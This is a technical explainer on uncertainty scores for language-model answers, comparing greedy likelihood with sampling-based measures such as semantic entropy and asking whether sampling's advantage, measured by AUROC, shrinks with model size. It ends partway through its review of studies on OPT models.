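# Does the advantage of sampling-based uncertainty over likelihood scores shrink as language models grow?

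## What are sampling-based and likelihood-based uncertainty scores?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its answers to factual questions read equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so fluency doesn't help identify errors. An uncertainty score is a number given with each answer that tends to be high when the answer is wrong. A system can use it to hold back the most doubtful answers or pass those questions to a person.

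Likelihood-based and sampling-based scores, two of the main families of uncertainty score, differ in how many answers they need. A likelihood score combines the probabilities that the model computed while writing a single answer, so it needs no further generation. A sampling-based score needs several answers to the same question, usually about ten, so it takes several times as much computation. In most versions, the score rises as those answers diverge. Papers use different names for this same division. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 scores and separates "logit-based" from "sample-based" ones, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-sample from multi-sample methods.

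### How a model assigns probability to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: common words, or fragments that often run to three or four characters. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete answer $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

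$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is easier to handle. The log-probability of the answer is ln 0.8 + ln 0.5, or about −0.92.

A decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose each token the model writes. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a temperature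 of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the best continuation has probability 0.5, and after B, it has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36.

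### Likelihood scores

The simplest likelihood score adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the greedy answer $\hat{s}$ and reverses the sign. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, named it G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. Greedy likelihood is a shorter name for it:

$$\text{greedy likelihood} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\hat{s}_t \mid \hat{s}_{<t}, x)$$

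Although the short name suggests otherwise, a high value means an improbable answer. A greedy answer with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 scores 3.00. *LProp* (2026) includes a similar score, "sequence NLL", which is the same sum for whichever answer the model generated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) includes "maximum sequence probability", which is one minus the probability of the answer. Given the same set of answers, all three scores rank them in the same order from least to most uncertain.

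The sum has a bias. Every further token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most one, so long answers tend to score as more uncertain than short ones even when each token was a safe bet. Length-normalised likelihood divides by the number of tokens:

$$\text{length-normalised likelihood} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\hat{s}_t \mid \hat{s}_{<t}, x)$$

The exponential of the length-normalised score is the perplexity, which many papers report instead. Length normalisation can reverse the ranking of two answers. For example, suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.5, and another is ten tokens with probability 0.9 each. Their greedy likelihood scores are 0.69 and 1.05, so the long answer looks more uncertain. After length normalisation, the scores are 0.69 and 0.11, so the short answer looks more uncertain.

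It isn't clear whether likelihood scores should be normalised by length. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) does so in its experiments but concedes that the practice has little theoretical justification. Aichberger and colleagues argue against it using scoring rules, which are functions that grade a probabilistic forecast against what happened. If the grade is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, the matching measure of uncertainty is entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all possible answers. Another rule grades only whether the outcome was the forecast's top choice, and its matching measure is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. Greedy likelihood approximates this second measure (up to a logarithm, which doesn't change the ranking), but dividing by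 length breaks the approximation.

### Predictive entropy and semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Applied to whole answers, it goes by the name predictive entropy:

$$PE(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x) \ln p(s \mid x) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p(s^{(m)} \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute the exact sum for a real model. Vocabularies hold well over 100,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{25}$ possible five-token sequences. The estimate on the right replaces the sum with $M$ sampled answers, $s^{(1)}$ to $s^{(M)}$, and averages their negative log-probabilities. Each term has the same form as greedy likelihood but uses a randomly sampled answer, and the estimate needs several such answers.

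Predictive entropy counts each wording as a separate outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) argues that a model split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters to a user. It proposes semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, which takes four steps to compute.

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
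2. Sort them into semantic clusters, so that answers in one cluster mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster: $p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$.
4. Take the entropy over the clusters: $SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$.

Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature in the first step made answers more varied but less accurate. They got their best results at 0.5, and at 1.5 many of the samples were nonsense. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but cut off the least probable tokens, and found that such details had little effect on their results.

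The second step, which is new to this method, groups the answers into clusters by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, using a second model to judge whether each answer entails (logically implies) the other. Both judgements take the question into account, because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. If entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins the cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases from each of two question sets and found it right in 92.7 per cent of cases on one and about 95 per cent on the other. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, instead.

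The clustering can split answers that belong together or merge answers that don't. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm put these in different clusters, which made a correct answer look uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, gives an example of wrongly merged answers. Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" in one sample and "central nervous system" in another, and the algorithm put these in the same cluster even though they differ on what is inflamed.

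Still, the clusters are quite informative about whether the model is right. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the largest model they tested, using the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The answers fell into 1.89 clusters on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong.

Ten samples seldom cover every meaning the model could have produced, so the entropy over clusters in the last step is an estimate, and the two Oxford papers estimate it differently. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) take a plain average of the negative log-probabilities of the observed clusters. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one and weight each logarithm by its cluster's probability, as in the formula in step 4. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 estimator, read literally, returns 1.20 and the 2024 estimator returns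 0.33. OATML reports that the change gave much better results. "Semantic entropy" figures from 2023 and 2024 may therefore be rather different scores, which affects comparisons between papers.

### Scores that only count answers

Some commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy gets by without them: it keeps the clusters and estimates the probability of each from its share of the samples. With $n_c$ of the $M$ answers in cluster $c$,

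$$DSE(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the full version. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by $\ln M$, so that it ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of samples.

Counting meanings can miss rare ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value when samples are few. For example, if a model gives 0.9 of its probability to one meaning and 0.1 to another, there is a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, chance that ten samples all miss the second meaning and the score is exactly zero.

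Sampling repetition is simpler still, since it needs no clustering. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, produce one greedy answer, draw ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, and take the share of the samples that match the greedy answer exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{ s^{(m)} = \hat{s} \}$$

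High repetition indicates confidence, so the uncertainty score is $1 - R$. Cole and colleagues argue for counting over likelihood partly on practical grounds. Decoding settings such as temperature change how often an answer appears without changing its recorded likelihood. Several strings may also express the same answer, in which case the likelihood of any one string understates the answer's total probability. They also tried replacing exact matching with a learned equivalence test, which made no meaningful difference on their short answers.

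### The capital of France

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows how the scores differ. A model answers "What is the capital of France?" In the first case, it gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second case, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", with the same probabilities.

In the first case every answer has its own meaning, so clustering changes nothing. Both entropies are

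$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23 \approx 0.94$$

In the second case "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one cluster with probability 0.9, and semantic entropy drops to

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.23 \approx 0.33$$

Both times, greedy decoding returns "Paris" and greedy likelihood is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The table also shows the two counting scores, assuming ten samples split exactly five, four and one.

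| Score | Paris, Rome, London | Paris, It's Paris, London |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Sampling repetition | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the scores that cluster answers by meaning distinguish uncertainty about the city from uncertainty about the phrasing. Drawing more answers does not help by itself, since predictive entropy and sampling repetition both use ten samples here and each gives the same score in both cases. The example does favor the clustering scores, though. If a model always replied with only the city's name, there would be no uncertainty about phrasing, and greedy likelihood would be at much less of a disadvantage.

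### AUROC and the sampling advantage

To compare scores, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and check how well each score separates the two groups. The usual yardstick is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Santilli and colleagues write it as a probability. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty score of a random correct answer and $u_j$ that of a random wrong one,

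$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j)$$

with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks every correct answer below every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Only the order matters, which is why one can compare a log-probability with an entropy although they run on different scales.

Here are five invented answers, three correct and two wrong.

| Answer | Correct? | Greedy likelihood | Discrete semantic entropy |
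|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | yes | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | no | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 5 | no | 1.60 | 1.28 |

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Greedy likelihood ranks five of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. It gets the pair of answers 3 and 4 wrong because the correct answer has the higher uncertainty score, perhaps due to unusual wording. Semantic entropy ranks all six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

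The sampling advantage is the AUROC of a sampling-based score minus the AUROC of a likelihood score, for the same model and the same questions. It is 0.17 in the example, but it can also be negative. Suppose all ten samples had repeated wrong answer 4 in various wordings. Its semantic entropy would then be zero, tied with answers 1 and 2 and lower than answer 3. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would fall to 4/6 and the sampling advantage to −0.17. Such ties are common enough to watch for. When *Semantic Energy* (2025) restricted a test to questions on which all samples fell into one cluster, semantic entropy was the same for every question, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

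Real differences are often smaller than those in a toy example. Using Google's PaLM model, Cole and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.844 for sampling repetition and 0.826 for likelihood on TriviaQA, a sampling advantage of 0.018. On unambiguous questions taken from Google searches, sampling repetition scored 0.830 and likelihood 0.843, a sampling advantage of −0.013.

Under this definition, predictive entropy is a sampling-based score, though it is easy to mistake for a low-compute alternative because its formula uses probabilities. *LProp* draws ten answers to compute it, the same number as for semantic entropy, and Vashurin and colleagues rate the compute needed for both as high and that for sequence probability and perplexity as low. The common comparison between semantic entropy and predictive entropy therefore doesn't test sampling against a single pass. Farquhar and colleagues, for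 example, report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for a length-normalised predictive entropy, and the gap of 0.10 measures what clustering adds once the samples have been drawn.

Kuhn and colleagues also leave greedy likelihood out of their main comparisons. They compare semantic entropy with predictive entropy (with and without length normalisation), the word overlap among sampled answers, and a method that shows the model its own samples and then asks whether a proposed answer is true. All of these need samples. Aichberger and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for omitting single-answer baselines. Their own averages give this criticism some support, since semantic entropy (0.690) beats predictive entropy (0.677) but loses to greedy likelihood (0.721).

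### The hypothesis

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The open models in this literature mostly have between about 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The hypothesis being tested is that the advantage of sampling shrinks as this number grows. Under this hypothesis, a small model's token probabilities are noisy, so ten samples recover information that one answer lacks. A large model's probabilities would be good enough that its greedy likelihood performs nearly as well as semantic entropy, and the extra samples add little.

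*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) comes closest to describing such a pattern. In its tests of ten open models on clinical questions, larger models tended to give more reliable uncertainty scores, while semantic entropy already worked well on the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters. If likelihood scores improve with size and semantic entropy starts out good, the gap between them should close. However, the evidence that likelihood scores improve is weak. The improvement with size was clearest when the models stated their confidence in words, and greedy likelihood did poorly on most of the models, including large ones. The hypothesis predicts more specifically that, within a family of models that differ in little but size and are tested on the same questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy minus the AUROC of greedy likelihood should fall towards zero as the models get larger, because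 greedy likelihood improves.

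## Why might the advantage shrink, or grow, with model size?

Unlike semantic entropy, greedy likelihood depends on how a model phrases its answer. Splitting greedy likelihood into a part for meaning and a part for wording helps show when this matters. Most arguments about model size concern one of these parts.

### Likelihood as meaning plus wording

Take the greedy answer $\hat{s}$, and let $c$ be the cluster of all possible answers with the same meaning. The probability of $\hat{s}$ is the probability that the model expresses this meaning at all, times the probability that it uses this wording given the meaning:

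$$p(\hat{s} \mid x) = p(c \mid x) \cdot p(\hat{s} \mid c, x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the left side into greedy likelihood and the right side into a sum:

$$-\ln p(\hat{s} \mid x) = \underbrace{-\ln p(c \mid x)}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{\left(-\ln p(\hat{s} \mid c, x)\right)}_{\text{wording}}$$

In the Paris example, the model gave "Paris" probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, so their shared meaning has probability 0.9. Given that meaning, the probability of the wording "Paris" is 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. The meaning term is therefore 0.105 and the wording term is 0.588, which add up to the greedy likelihood of 0.693. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the meaning term becomes 0.693 and the wording term becomes zero. The total is unchanged, but it now reflects only doubt about the city, whereas before it mostly reflected doubt about phrasing.

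The wording term doesn't affect AUROC if it is the same for every question, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives its leading meaning probability 0.9 on question A and 0.5 on question B. If each meaning has a single wording, the greedy likelihood score is 0.11 for A and 0.69 for B, so B correctly looks more uncertain. If the greedy wording gets only 0.3 of the meaning's probability on A, the score for A rises to 1.31 and A wrongly looks more uncertain. If the same happens on B, its score rises to 1.90 and the order is correct again.

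Variation in the wording term can even help identify errors, if a model's phrasing is less predictable when its answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues similarly suggest that the bias against long answers may be useful on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are very short and a long answer may be more likely to be wrong. Dividing by length changed their predictive entropy results substantially on CoQA, a conversational dataset with both short and longer answers, but not on TriviaQA. So clustering helps to the extent that the wording term varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness.

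Splitting probability across wordings can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose it assigns probability 0.4 to "Rome", 0.3 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "It's Paris". "Rome" is the most probable string, although the two Paris answers total 0.6. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although they mean the same thing.

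### Reasons for the advantage to shrink

Larger models may put nearly all the probability of each short answer on one wording. The wording term would then approach zero, greedy likelihood would approach the meaning term, and clustering would have little variation in wording to remove.

A prompt can reduce wording noise without any change in model size. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on multiple-choice questions. It added up the probability of the listed choices and treated the remainder as an upper limit on the probability lost to synonyms. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that choice would reach only 0.45 and still lose. When the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples,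 synonyms could have changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions on at most 5 per cent of questions. Short-answer tests that put examples in the prompt may therefore start with little wording noise, which leaves less for a larger model to remove.

A model can also concentrate probability on the expected wording without knowing the answer. For two of the six models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, listing the choices raised the choices' total probability but substantially lowered accuracy.

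Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the effects of model size (8 or 13 billion parameters against 70 billion), instruction tuning, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt across the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They measured concentration by the branching factor, which is the exponential of the entropy per token, or the effective number of choices for the next token. Instruction tuning had by far the largest effect, typically dividing the branching factor by two to five, while size had a secondary effect.

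In one direct comparison, model size had little effect on the branching factor. On science and mathematics questions, with worked reasoning and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for an 8-billion-parameter base model and 1.31 for a 70-billion-parameter one. For the tuned versions, it was 1.31 and 1.28. Such small differences are weak support for the idea that size removes wording noise. The outputs were also long, and the branching factor counts choices of meaning together with choices of wording.

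The advantage might also shrink because ten samples cannot distinguish one high confidence level from another. If the most likely meaning has probability $q$, all ten samples express it with probability $q^{10}$.

| Probability of the leading meaning | Chance that all ten samples express it | Meaning term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

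When all ten sampled answers to a question agree in meaning, discrete semantic entropy is zero, so all such questions tie. The 2024 version of semantic entropy also ties them, because it rescales the single cluster's probability to one. The 2023 version, read literally, avoids the tie by leaving that probability unscaled. Likelihood can still rank these questions. If larger models are more confident on a fixed set of questions, more of those questions will tie. Taking more samples breaks these ties only slowly. If each sample has a 0.99 probability of giving the model's main answer, a hundred samples will all give it 37 per cent of the time, and at a probability of 0.999 they will do so 90 per cent of the time.

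How much ties cost depends on whether wrong answers tie too. Let $t_C$ be the share of correct answers on which all samples agree, and $t_W$ the same share for wrong answers. A fraction $t_C t_W$ of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer then tie, and each counts as half. If likelihood ranks a fraction $a$ of those pairs correctly, using it to break the ties would raise the AUROC by

$$t_C \, t_W \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

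With $t_C = 0.8$, $t_W = 0.3$ and $a = 0.6$, the gain is 0.024. If only 5 per cent of wrong answers tie ($t_W = 0.05$), the gain falls to 0.004. The argument therefore depends on models often repeating the same wrong answer across samples.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that token-level confidence can in principle catch such answers, since a model may repeat an answer while giving it a low probability. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how well this works on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When answers were clustered by word overlap, all ten samples from tuned models fell into one cluster on 40 per cent of the questions. Semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.5 on these questions, while token entropy, which averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities within one answer, scored 0.603. Token entropy needs only a single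 answer, but it is not the same as greedy likelihood, and it scored only 0.52 over all the questions.

Size alone doesn't explain how common the ties were. Liu found a single cluster on 28.5 per cent of questions for a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but on 1.0 per cent for the base version of that model. The figure was 1.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 5.5 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

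Likelihood is also limited in what it can recover from ties, because the meaning term differs by only about 0.10 between a meaning with probability 0.90 and one with probability 0.999. Likelihood can use that difference only if the wording term varies by less, which is plausible for one-word answers in a fixed format but unlikely for full sentences.

### Reasons for the advantage to grow

Longer answers leave more room for wording choices that don't affect the facts. When a model chooses between two equally likely phrasings, the choice adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the wording term. The meaning term rises by only 0.59 when the probability of the meaning drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so one extra choice of phrasing outweighs a large difference in confidence. If larger models write fuller and more varied answers, greedy likelihood will get noisier, and clustering will have more noise to remove.

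Dividing by length doesn't solve this. A decisive token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to greedy likelihood, but in a twenty-token answer it adds only 0.035 to the length-normalised score. Yang and colleagues prove that as a sampled answer gets longer, its negative log-probability per token approaches the average entropy of its next-token distributions. The length-normalised likelihood of a long sampled answer therefore mostly measures how many words the model could have used at each step, and a single name or date has little effect on it.

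It is less clear whether the wording term grows with model size. A large tuned model may write more tokens than a small base model, which raises the term, but have far fewer plausible choices at each token, which lowers it, so the net effect needs to be measured.

The other argument for growth is that larger models know more. A model that knows little may give different answers across samples for many reasons, while one that knows more may do so mainly when it lacks the answer. Disagreement between samples would then be a better guide to correctness. Kuhn and colleagues report that semantic entropy's lead over other sampling-based scores grew with model size, which would fit this argument.

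Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model calibrated in this sense is right on, for example, 70 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent. They ran more than 650 experiments with trivia, factual and mathematics questions, on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families.

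Base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or in a full sentence, including those with at most a billion parameters. Calibration showed no trend with size or accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. A model that was right on only 60 per cent of the questions where it gave its most probable meaning a 70 per cent chance could improve on that objective by lowering that probability. Pretraining should remove such easily corrected errors, provided that the model can predict which meanings it is likely to express before it starts writing.

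For base models, this rules out the simplest version of the knowledge argument, in which agreement among samples is less well calibrated in small models. Another version remains possible, in which a larger model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply without being better calibrated. For example, suppose two calibrated models each answer half of their questions correctly. If one has a confidence of 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, its AUROC is 0.60. If the other has confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, its AUROC is 0.90.

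Sharper separation could still leave the gap unchanged or even narrow it, because greedy likelihood also includes the meaning term. When confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the meaning term rises by 0.41, and one 50/50 choice between phrasings is enough to reverse the order. When confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the term rises by 2.20, and reversing the order takes four such choices. With the same wording noise, greedy likelihood would therefore trail clustering by less in the sharper model. Better knowledge may raise the AUROC of semantic entropy while shrinking the sampling advantage.

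Tuning complicates matters further because it can make models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 per cent. Overconfidence doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC, since raising every confidence can leave the order unchanged. With only ten samples, though, it gives more questions tied scores.

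Step-by-step reasoning can cause the opposite calibration error, underconfidence. When base models reasoned through grade-school math problems before answering, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the alternatives. In such cases, disagreement between samples overstates the chance that the answer is wrong.

### What the theory behind greedy likelihood adds

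Aichberger and colleagues defend greedy likelihood on more general grounds, with the same scoring rules that they use against length normalisation. Each rule $S(p, s')$ sets a penalty for a forecast $p$ when the outcome is $s'$, and a model's uncertainty is the penalty it should expect if the outcomes come from its own distribution. The logarithmic rule, with penalty $-\ln p(s' \mid x)$, leads to predictive entropy. The zero-one rule has a penalty of 0 if $s'$ is the model's most probable answer $s^*$, and 1 otherwise. Since the model produces $s^*$ with probability $p(s^* \mid x)$, the expected penalty is

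$$\mathbb{E}\left[S_{0\text{-}1}\right] = 1 - p(s^* \mid x)$$

This ranks questions in the same order as $-\ln p(s^* \mid x)$, which is called min-entropy in information theory and never exceeds predictive entropy. Replacing $s^*$ with the greedy answer gives greedy likelihood.

The full expected penalty includes uncertainty about whether the model has the right parameters. Computing that part would require averaging over every plausible setting of billions of parameters, and Aichberger and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, leave it out. The remaining part describes the model's own distribution, so neither greedy likelihood nor semantic entropy will flag a falsehood that the model has learned firmly.

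The derivation also gives no reason to ignore meaning, since either scoring rule can be applied to strings or to clusters. The logarithmic rule gives predictive entropy for strings and semantic entropy for clusters. The zero-one rule gives greedy likelihood for strings. For clusters it gives one minus the probability of the leading meaning, a measure that Aichberger and colleagues call maximum cluster probability. This measure ranks questions in the same order as the meaning term whenever the greedy answer belongs to the leading cluster. In the Paris example with two wordings, the zero-one uncertainty is 0.5 for strings and 0.1 for clusters. Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether the cluster version can be estimated with little compute, since the obvious method needs several samples. Their argument for using strings is therefore mainly that string scores take less compute and are easier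 to estimate.

Their theorem addresses the ease of estimation. It gives the number of samples $N$ that is enough to estimate each quantity to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. For samples drawn from the model's own distribution, the conditions are

$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon} \ln \frac{1}{\delta} \quad \text{(min-entropy)}, \qquad N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta} \quad \text{(predictive entropy)}$$

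Here $P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best answer's, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities an answer can have. The condition for min-entropy comes from the chance that every sample misses this near-best group. The condition for predictive entropy comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average of bounded numbers is likely to differ from its expected value.

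Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.05, the near-best answers have half the probability, and log-probabilities span a range of 10. Then six samples are enough for min-entropy and 738 for predictive entropy. Sampling at a lower temperature can reduce the number needed for min-entropy, because it favours probable answers. For predictive entropy, it adds a correction, which is squared in the sample-size condition.

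These numbers exaggerate the contrast. Both conditions give a sufficient number of samples, which may be more than necessary, and Hoeffding's inequality often greatly overestimates the number needed. The theorem also compares min-entropy with the entropy over strings. Semantic entropy may be much easier to estimate, since ten samples often contain only a few meanings. The theorem also concerns the best of $N$ random samples, while greedy likelihood uses one greedy answer.

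The simulation does cover greedy decoding. It used artificial distributions over sequences of two to four tokens, with vocabularies of 20 or 100, so that exact values could be calculated. These distributions resembled those of language models, with a few tokens taking most of the probability at each step. Estimates of predictive entropy varied widely when there were few samples. Greedy decoding found the most probable sequence in every setting but one, where finding it required a beam search of width two, which keeps the two best partial sequences at each step.

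A quantity isn't a better predictor of error just because it is easier to estimate. The number of tokens in an answer, for example, can be counted exactly, but nobody would expect it to be the best predictor. The simulation could not test prediction because its artificial sequences had no synonyms and no right answers. The paper's AUROC experiments on real models do test it, and in one of them greedy likelihood did better than the likelihood of a randomly sampled answer. This suggests that a likelihood score works better when it uses an answer close to the most probable one, but it doesn't show whether clusters or strings predict errors better.

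The theorem has no term for model size either. If larger models concentrate their probability, $P_\epsilon$ rises and min-entropy becomes easier to estimate, but estimates of entropy also become steadier. Estimates can also be accurate to within $\epsilon$ and still be tied. With two meanings at probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the true semantic entropy is 0.13, and at 0.999 and 0.001 it is 0.008. An estimate of zero is close to both values but doesn't show which is higher.

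### Predictions by answer length and training

The table shows how the sampling advantage would change as models get larger if each argument held alone. The arguments for shrinking apply mainly to short answers and the phrasing argument applies to long ones, so a study that tests only one length could miss a change that appears at the other. The entries for informative disagreement follow the original argument, although the calibration results and the shared meaning term both weaken it.

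| Argument | Base model, short answers | Base model, long answers | Tuned model, short answers | Tuned model, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording takes most of the probability | Shrinks | Little change | Little left to shrink | Little change |
| All samples agree, so questions tie | Shrinks if questions are easy | Little change, as wording noise hides small differences | Shrinks most | Little change, for the same reason |
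| Phrasing becomes longer and more varied | Little change | Grows | Little change | Grows, unless tuning narrows the phrasing |
| Disagreement becomes more informative | Grows | Grows | Unclear, as tuning can break calibration | Unclear, for the same reason |

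## What did the studies that varied model size find?

To test directly whether sampling's advantage over likelihood shrinks as models grow, a study must compute both greedy likelihood and a sampling-based score on the same questions, using models of several sizes from one family. The best-known experiment on size, from 2023, used such models but didn't include a likelihood score. It found that semantic entropy's lead over other sampling-based scores widened as the models grew. Two later experiments included likelihood. One found no steady trend in sampling's advantage across three sizes of Google's PaLM models. The other, on Meta's Llama-3.1 models, found that the advantage grew rather than shrank with size in the instruction-tuned versions and had no consistent direction in the base versions.

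These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have overtaken every model tested. They are still useful evidence on whether size matters within a model family, but weaker evidence on how any current model behaves.

### OPT from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, at 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The models answered about 8,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and about 8,000 CoQA questions from supplied passages. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they checked 200 answers from each dataset by hand, this rule matched their judgement for 96 per cent of the TriviaQA answers and 89 per cent of the CoQA answers.

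On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy and its lead over the other scores both rose steadily with model size. On CoQA, semantic entropy led clearly only at the larger sizes. Even at 30 billion parameters, the lead was modest. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.802 for length-normalised predictive entropy. On CoQA, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753, and the lead of 0.014 shrank to 0.002 when only exact matches with the reference counted as correct. Kuhn and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for CoQA, where a correct answer can take many forms.

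The other scores all need several samples too, including p(True), the probability that the model calls an answer true after seeing its own samples. The widening lead therefore shows that clustering became more useful as OPT grew, but not that sampling became more useful compared with a single pass.

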